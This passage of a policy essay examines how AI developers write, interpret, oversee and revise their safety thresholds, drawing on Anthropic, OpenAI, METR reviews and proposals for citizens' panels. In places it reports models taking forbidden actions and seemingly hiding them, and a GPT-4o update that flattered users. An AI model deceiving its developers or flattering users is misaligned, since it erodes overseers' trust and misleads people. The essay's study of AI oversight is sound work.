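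Propaganda usually does its damage gradually, so OpenAI's reasoning is consistent with its decision to track only severe harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Yet a model specification can require a model to refuse a request without setting conditions for when the company should withhold the model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI no longer rates its models in this category, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether its choice was a mistake, and the public might not know if a later model had reached the old "high" level.

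The old category probably wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update anyway. The update made the model too ready to agree with people, and the category covered a model's power to change their minds.

### Levels that Anthropic never defined

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, put off defining the higher safety levels but promised to define the tests for each new level by the time the company built models at the level below. Anthropic dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it first activated ASL-3. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. GovAI notes that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

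This became a practical problem as models got better at research. One threshold in the 2025 policy was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to show in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

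Anthropic had a reasonable argument for leaving future safeguards unspecified, since a detailed list written in 2023 might have required the wrong ones. But it could still have specified what had to happen by default if the safeguards were not ready. An assembly could set that default without knowing anything about computer security.

A threshold can also cover too much. The February 2026 policy's threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this description already fit Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such groups more productive in general. It judged that the danger it had meant to describe did not yet exist, and it rewrote the threshold in May. The new test is whether a well-resourced team could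 use a model in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

### The cases compared

| Case | Rule in force | What the model could do | What the developer did | Did the rule cause the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No cyber threshold | Find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | Limited it to selected organisations | No |
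| Astra, 2026 | Critical cyber threshold from 2025 | Possibly reach that threshold, as far as OpenAI knew when it first acted | Paused some work, then restricted the strongest functions | Largely |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Weapons threshold | Possibly give significant help with weapons | Activated ASL-3 safeguards | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Ban on sycophancy, with no matching release criterion | Flatter users and endorse bad ideas | Released it, then withdrew it | No |
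| Persuasion, 2025 | "High" threshold, until removed | Reach "medium" in 2024 | Removed the category | No model is known to have tested it |
| Anthropic's higher levels, 2023–2026 | Standards promised but never clearly defined | Come close to automating junior research | Replaced the threshold | No |
| Novel weapons, 2026 | "Significant help" threshold | Meet the literal wording | Followed the intended meaning, then rewrote the threshold | No |

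These cases can't show how often rules fail, because they were chosen for being well documented and illustrating different problems. Failures also attract more attention than successes. When a company correctly finds that a model is below every threshold and releases it, the rule may have worked, but few people will write about it.

In some of the failures, the company already knew about the danger but had no rule for when to hold a model back because of it. This was true of Anthropic with cyberattacks, and of OpenAI with persuasion and flattery.

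### Would people in 2020 have demanded a pause?

Some critics argue that AI developers should also honour "retroactive if-then commitments", the conditions that people would have written a few years ago if asked. In 2020, many people might have agreed that companies should pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. The critics say that models have now done this, or come close enough to leave doubt. They conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

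There is evidence that models have met this condition. Anthropic reported rare cases in which its models took actions they clearly should not have, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide this deliberately. It called these findings warning signs and found the industry's rapid progress towards superhuman systems alarming, but it continued development. Someone who wrote the condition in 2020 could fairly say that people had grown used to behaviour that would once have shocked them.

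Hindsight weakens the argument, because people who already know what models have done can easily choose conditions that models have met, and nobody can check what the public would have agreed to in 2020. "Appears to deceive" is also very broad, covering both a model that hides a shortcut in a test and one that secretly sabotages its developer's security.

Cautious decisions that companies actually made offer a better test. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, because it was unsure how people would misuse it. Mowshowitz thinks this caution was reasonable at the time, even though the model turned out to be harmless. A rule from that period against releasing any model that writes convincing text would have banned every modern chatbot. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October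 2024, the company changed this threshold so that reaching it would only prompt further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not need ASL-3 protection.

Early conditions can therefore be too strict. A model meeting one doesn't prove that a pause is right, though it does give the developer something to explain. The proposed way of ending the pause also has a problem, because if safety researchers all had to agree, a few who wanted a permanent halt could hold out indefinitely, as Buchanan and Tullock warned about unanimity.

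The idea would work better if people wrote the conditions down now. An assembly could record what a model would have to do by 2028 for its members to demand a halt, and why. If a model then met a condition and the developer carried on, everyone could compare the developer's explanation with the reasons the members had recorded.

### Drafting for surprises

The simplest way to fix a missing category is to add a residual clause covering severe dangers the rule does not list. Anthropic's policy has a weak one, in which the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases its other commitments do not cover. This obliges the company to consider a pause but not to take any particular action.

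A stronger clause would specify how severe the danger must be and what happens by default. For legal compliance, Anthropic already uses a separate definition of catastrophic risk that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A drafter could borrow those figures:

> If tests suggest that a model would significantly raise the chance of an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and no threshold covers that danger, the developer must not release the model generally until outside reviewers have examined its safeguards.

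This clause would almost certainly have applied to Mythos Preview, while still allowing Anthropic to give the model to selected defenders. It probably wouldn't have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o. For less severe problems, a developer could let a small group of testers delay a launch for a few days by giving written reasons, regardless of the standard test results. People could still argue over what "significantly" means in the clause, as they could with the weapons thresholds, but they would do so before release, while the model stayed restricted.

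Drafters could also require a developer to pause and consult when a model's test results surprise it. Before testing, the developer would record the results it expected. Suppose it predicts that a model will succeed in 5–20% of attempts at a hacking test, and the model succeeds in 70%. The developer would then have to delay general release for two weeks and consult outside specialists, even if the model had crossed no threshold. An outside evaluator should approve the forecasts, because a company could otherwise avoid surprises by predicting a range wide enough to include almost any result. Anthropic took a step in this direction when early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable led it to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely.

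Two weeks is too short to convene a new assembly. But a dozen members of an earlier one, who had already learned about the subject, could meet online and say whether the new danger resembled the ones their assembly had wanted to restrict. They would need a confidential briefing if the details could help an attacker.

Drafters can find some gaps before a rule takes effect by running scenario exercises. They would describe several imaginary models, such as one that can break into most computers, one that flatters lonely users and one that persuades voters, and work out what the draft requires for each. Where it requires nothing, they would have to decide whether they meant that. Comparing the draft with other companies' frameworks would be even easier, and in February 2026 Anthropic would have seen from such a comparison that OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks. Citizens are well placed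 to take part in the exercises, because they don't need to know how an imaginary model works to say whether they would want a company to release it. The exercises only cover dangers that somebody has imagined, so the drafters would still need a residual clause to cover other dangers.

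## Who interprets the rule when a decision is due?

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park to argue that general words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature he later called the "open texture" of law. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the answer is less clear for a bicycle, a child's pedal car or a pair of roller skates. A careful drafter could add bicycles and roller skates to the ban, but could not list everything that people will one day ride. Somebody has to decide the doubtful cases, and Hart thought they would have to consider what the ban was for.

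Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the clear cases depend on purpose. Suppose veterans want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think the ban was meant to keep out monuments. Anthropic made a similar judgment when it set aside the literal wording of its old threshold for novel weapons. Its reading was reasonable, but the company did not need anyone outside it to agree.

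### Had AI progress "dramatically" accelerated?

Anthropic's policy calls the doubling in its automated-research threshold a "dramatic acceleration". The new pace must be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. It would be easy to tell whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold if progress had stayed on its old trend, or if it had quadrupled while AI did all the research. In 2026, the pace was somewhere near double, which made the threshold harder to apply.

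In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

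In early November, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met.

Better data would have settled some of this disagreement, but some of it was about the policy's wording. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic "expects", without saying how confident the company has to be. If Anthropic puts the chance of a doubling at 45%, someone reading literally would probably say it doesn't expect one, while someone who thinks of the threshold as an early warning might say it does. An assembly could have decided this when the rule was written, because it depends on how much doubt people will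 accept.

### Who decides inside the companies?

The table compares how the three developers reach a decision. The OpenAI column is based on the company's April 2025 framework, and the Google DeepMind column is based on the February 2025 edition of its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Internal specialists, who draft a risk report | Technical staff, who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who test the model and draft a response plan |
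| Who advises | Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No separate adviser named |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses | One or more internal councils |
| What the board does | Usually learns of the decision after approval | Can review the decision and reverse it | Not specified |
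| What the public sees | A redacted risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | Test results for major releases | Test summaries for major releases |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is explicitly responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same person approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, and can receive complaints about violations. Staff can complain anonymously and can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

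The chief executive and this officer approve each risk report before they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of the company's directors. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust must both approve. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version is misleading.

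OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the chief executive decides, and the board can overrule the chief executive. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. Google DeepMind's framework listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. It did not specify which council would prevail if they disagreed.

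Apart from the trustees at Anthropic, nobody outside these companies has a vote. The people who decide whether a rule covers a doubtful case work for a company that usually earns more if the rule doesn't apply. They may still decide honestly, and they know the models better than anyone else. A board that can reverse their decisions is a useful check only if it hears about them in time, and its directors must also consider the company's commercial success.

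### Did Anthropic publish its discussion of Mythos Preview on time?

The version of Anthropic's policy in force in March 2026 required the company to publish a discussion of a new model's risks:

- when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report;
- within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

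Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days later.

A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that Anthropic probably acted too late under the clause on public deployment. In its system card, Anthropic treated the April release as triggering the duty, although it was giving access only to selected organisations. But the announcement mentioned that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. The policy did not define public deployment, and the critic saw no principled reason to count access for some 40 further organisations but not the earlier access. The critic would count any use outside Anthropic.

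The best defence the critic could think of was that public deployment began only when those further organisations received access, presumably on 7 April. Anthropic's discussion would then have been on time, but a company could give a powerful model to some of the world's largest software firms for weeks before it had to explain itself to the public.

The critic was less sure about the 30-day clause. The 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model posed significant extra risks, and the policy set no deadline for determining this. Anthropic published late if it reached that conclusion on 24 February, but on time if it did so two weeks later. Readers could not tell which had happened, because the company never said plainly whether it thought the model posed such risks.

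The word "significant" was also ambiguous, because it could refer to the total risk or to the increase. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A very low total wouldn't qualify, but the increase might. The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, which produced a strong argument that the clause applied. The critic thought the argument was overconfident and called the matter "iffy".

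By July, Anthropic had reworded the internal clause to cover risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed, which makes it clearer that "significantly" refers to the increase. But the 30 days still begin when Anthropic makes the determination, which has no deadline, and the section on timing still does not define public deployment.

The critic describes most of this as nitpicking, and a few weeks' delay in publishing probably made little difference to the danger. But the critic worried that Anthropic might be unable to follow its own checklist. The 30-day clause has a more basic flaw, because a developer that chooses when its own deadline starts can hardly miss it.

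### Evaluators with desks in the office

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

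METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with less access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. The criticism was useful, but it came three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and a month after it announced Mythos Preview.

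For a later review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed those terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They added that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further. Anthropic said it could not publish some of the evidence on its models, because malicious users might exploit it or because it was commercially sensitive, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their reasoning. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access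 to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic could still require it to redact some sensitive findings.

### What METR found, and what it could publish

The largest test so far of what outsiders can learn is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not request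 or receive access to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

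METR's range runs from well below Anthropic's threshold to well above it. So even after METR had eleven weeks of exceptional access, somebody still had to judge whether "about twice, but possibly 1.3" counted as a doubling that the company observed or expected.

METR's work did correct the public record. METR said that Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Only someone with access to the company's private data could have established this.

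Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could make the danger worse. But removing such information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to any particular redaction.

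In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report. Mowshowitz also supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Elected representatives could then see evidence too sensitive to publish, but a committee would probably need more time than the company has when a decision is due.

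Anthropic's policy requires it to give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete copy of a risk report if the report covers models above the threshold for automated research and its redactions prevent outsiders from assessing its conclusions. The company asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic has now declared that threshold met, so the clause should apply to its next report redacted that heavily.

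In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators are ready to "verify" or "audit" safety. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, an evaluator's verdict is another expert judgment, and other experts need to see the evidence to test it.

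### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
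2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The fourth layer could help with interpretation, because directors would hear from an outside auditor as well as from the company's own managers. But the auditor's task is to assess whether controls work, so an auditor could confirm that a company's tests ran correctly without having any say over what "dramatic acceleration" means.

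The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) presents both sides.

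The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

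Without seeing the messages, an outsider cannot tell whose account is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a researcher can break them while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. Whoever is right, other employees will tell an evaluator less if they aren't sure which answers could get them fired. The company and the evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, on what staff may share, and by naming someone who can quickly settle doubtful requests.

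### Can the industry judge itself?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's plan because it leaves the AI industry to regulate itself. Bank supervisors can do their work because the law requires banks to admit them and banks that misbehave may face large fines, whereas an evaluator invited by a company has no such power behind it.

Karpf also expects money to erode evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries from people invested in the company, they have a conflict of interest. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply to join the company. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

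METR's arrangements partly answer this objection. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR was also willing to publish criticism of Anthropic. But none of this stops an evaluator from taking a job at Anthropic later, or requires the company to renew METR's access.

Defenders of Anthropic's approach can reply that complete outsiders lack access to private data and work too slowly. METR needed private data to discover that the August report understated the acceleration, and its reviews took months even when they were based on Anthropic's private reports. A new government inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists and acquire the same knowledge before it could interpret a threshold in a week.

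This reply is a good argument for putting evaluators inside companies, but it doesn't answer Karpf's point about authority. A law could require companies to admit evaluators, limit what companies may redact, and protect staff who speak to the evaluators. The same evaluators could then do the same work at the same speed without needing the company's permission to continue.

### A citizens' panel on call

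Evaluators can tell a developer how uncertain the evidence is, but they have no special claim to decide how much uncertainty a publicly approved rule was meant to allow. The public would need some way to take part in that decision after the original assembly has ended.

One option is for a standing panel of citizens chosen by lot to interpret the rule. The German-speaking community in eastern Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, with 24 members who serve for 18 months. They choose the topics for separate citizens' assemblies and track what the regional parliament does with the assemblies' recommendations. A similar panel for AI could learn about the subject in advance and meet within days when a developer is unsure what a rule requires.

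The panel might be told that the best estimate of how much AI progress had sped up was just below two times, with a real chance that the true figure was higher, and be asked whether the company should act as if it had crossed the threshold. It would not calculate the figure itself. Juries answer similar questions when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care, a phrase at least as vague as "dramatic acceleration", usually after a few days of hearing both sides. An AI panel would also need to hear two sides, perhaps the developer and an evaluator who favoured the stricter reading.

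Secrecy would be a serious difficulty. If Anthropic would not let METR publish its best evidence, it might be reluctant to show that evidence to 24 strangers. The panel could work from a summary that both the company and the evaluator had approved, but it would then depend on what they chose to include. After 18 months of briefings, its members might also come to see things as the company does, which is a reason to replace some of them every few months.

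### Reasons first, review later

A cheaper design would let the developer decide alone but require it to publish its interpretation of the rule, the main alternative it rejected, and its reasons. A mini-public could review these decisions every few months, and the mini-public's interpretations would apply to later cases. NICE gave this kind of explanation, without the later review, when it set out why it would not adopt a rule of rescue.

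In the Mythos dispute, Anthropic would have had to state whether it counted its partners' early access as public deployment. If the reviewers disagreed, they could have adopted the critic's definition before the next release. Major releases are about two months apart, so a six-week review would often finish in time for the next one.

This design takes the least time when a decision is due, but it doesn't protect against the first mistake. It also works only if the developer gives specific reasons, because reviewers would have nothing to examine in a statement like "We judged the risk acceptable."

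### Appeals, and the example of Meta's Oversight Board

An appeals body could correct individual decisions and guide later ones. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms, has done this since 2020. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's policy recommendations are advisory. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, not citizens chosen by lot, and Meta funds it through a trust.

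The board normally allows itself up to 90 days for a case, but its best-known decision took 104. Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account in January 2021 and referred the case to the board on 21 January. The board ruled on 5 May. It upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. If an appeals body for AI took as long to rule on a release, the developer would often announce its next model before the ruling.

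In 2023, the board introduced a faster procedure for urgent cases, with decisions in as little as 48 hours and no more than 30 days. It first used the procedure in December 2023 for two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, and published its decisions 12 days after announcing the cases. That timing would fit the schedule of many release decisions. But a few board members can watch a video and compare it with a written policy in an afternoon, while a dispute over a model's abilities may depend on months of test data.

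Somebody must also be able to appeal. A Facebook user whose post has been removed knows about it and has a reason to complain. But when a developer decides that a model falls below a threshold, the people at risk usually don't know there was a close decision. Evaluators and employees would therefore need the right to appeal on the public's behalf, and protection against dismissal if they use it.

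The value of an appeal also depends on what the developer can undo. Meta can restore a post, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after losing an appeal, although some harm may already have happened. A company that has published a model's weights cannot get them back. If a company plans to publish weights, a panel would have to meet before the release, or the rules would have to forbid publication until the appeal was over.

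## What holds developers to a rule, and who may change it?

An appeals body can hold a developer to a rule only until someone changes the rule. A developer that is allowed to rewrite its own rule can respond to an unwelcome ruling or test result by publishing a new version.

### Promises that become attractive to break

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want people to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believe this, nobody builds and the government saves the money. But once a town is there, the government will want to protect it. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government pays for the defences. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It can happen even if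 the government is sincere and learns nothing new, because its incentives change once people have acted.

A developer's promise to pause has the same weakness. In 2023, Anthropic gave up little by promising to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, because no model was near the weapons thresholds. A reputation for caution also helps a company hire. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice they associated with the company. By November 2026, Anthropic had far more to lose from a long pause. That month it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

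The political theorist Jon Elster examined a remedy, precommitment, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him, and he plugged their ears with wax. For Elster, people bind themselves by setting up something outside their own minds that makes it harder to change course. A firm resolution is not enough, which is why Ulysses relied on his crew.

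Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without the approval of an outside body. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them under this procedure. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

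However, a developer has a better reason than Ulysses to keep some freedom. Ulysses knew what the danger was and that it would end once the ship had passed. A developer that bound itself in 2023 could have ended up stuck with the wrong safeguards. The rule therefore needs some way to be changed, but that doesn't mean the developer should control it.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

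Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

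OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

Anthropic removed the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Its example was RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable attackers and which RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic could have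 defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The old rule may also have discouraged honesty. As GovAI explains, reaching a higher threshold could require very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular risk reports, a few commitments that it would keep whatever its competitors did, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists goals such as finding new ways to protect Anthropic's models and keeping central records of all critical AI development. The company grades its own progress and says the goals are not "hard commitments". It will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

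Anthropic's remaining promises to delay its most capable models depend on its competitors. One applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead and ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other applies when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

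GovAI's first reaction to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause was "rather negative". It thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also thought a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that a worrying report could not. GovAI became more positive after closer study. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it compared three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more. GovAI preferred the third, because a company that relies on an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its models add little risk.

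Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let an outside body decide whether a competitor's conduct justified using the escape clause. GovAI suggests smaller unconditional promises, such as keeping a minimum level of staffing for the roadmap's safety goals or getting board approval before deploying very capable models.

Some critics accuse Anthropic of making the commitment look more binding than it was. The policy did contain an escape clause, and the company had always called it a living document, but GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Anthropic also didn't use the escape clause. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen". For someone who joined the company in 2024 because of the pause commitment, the result was the same as if Anthropic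 had broken it.

Time inconsistency explains only part of the change, because Anthropic had also learned something since 2023, when it hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it reached the higher thresholds. If the promise depended on that help, the company should have made it an explicit condition. "We will pause, provided that governments have begun to restrain our competitors" would have impressed fewer people, but they would have known what Anthropic was promising.

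### Nine versions in less than three years

The dates below come from the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Days since the previous version | When Anthropic promised to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | If required safeguards were not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | If required safeguards were not ready, unless a competitor was passing the threshold without equivalent ones |
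| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | As in 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | For its most capable models, if it was clearly ahead or all relevant competitors had strong safety measures |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | As in 3.0, with an explicit right to pause at any time |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | As in 3.1 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | As in 3.1 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | As in 3.1 |

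The first version of Anthropic's rules lasted more than a year. After February 2026, Anthropic changed them four times in 134 days, about once every five weeks. An assembly that spent six months studying version 3.0, starting the day it appeared, would have reported on a text that Anthropic had already replaced four times.

A developer can revise its framework often and still be acting in good faith. GovAI welcomes frequent revision because it doubts that current frameworks will stay suitable as AI improves. A public mandate could remain valid through many revisions that only replaced an outdated test or corrected an ambiguous phrase, but not through one that changed how much danger the public had agreed to accept.

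Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic replaced that historical pace with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing much to research. By July, progress also had to be double the fastest rate the company had sustained without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. In April it was enough that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but by July this had to seem "likely".

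Suppose Anthropic measures progress in points on a capability index. It would expect to gain 10 points a year without AI's help, and the fastest pace it has sustained is 12. The April wording puts the threshold at 20 points a year, and the July wording puts it at 24. A gain of 22 points a year would then cross the April threshold but not the July one.

The July condition may have had a good technical reason, since it prevents a low forecast from turning ordinary progress into a "dramatic acceleration". But it also allows faster progress before anyone has to act, and an assembly that had approved the April wording would not have agreed to that. The April change raises a different problem, because the company itself has to estimate what would have happened without AI, whereas outsiders can at least argue about the historical pace using public evidence.

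A difficult case can also lead a developer to revise its rules while it is still dealing with that case. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Astra had exposed gaps in the framework, but a company that fills gaps at such a moment knows which of its models the new wording will affect.

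### Why each developer watches the other

A simple game can illustrate Anthropic's argument about competitors. Two developers, A and B, each choose to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, considering both profit and the danger of a catastrophe.

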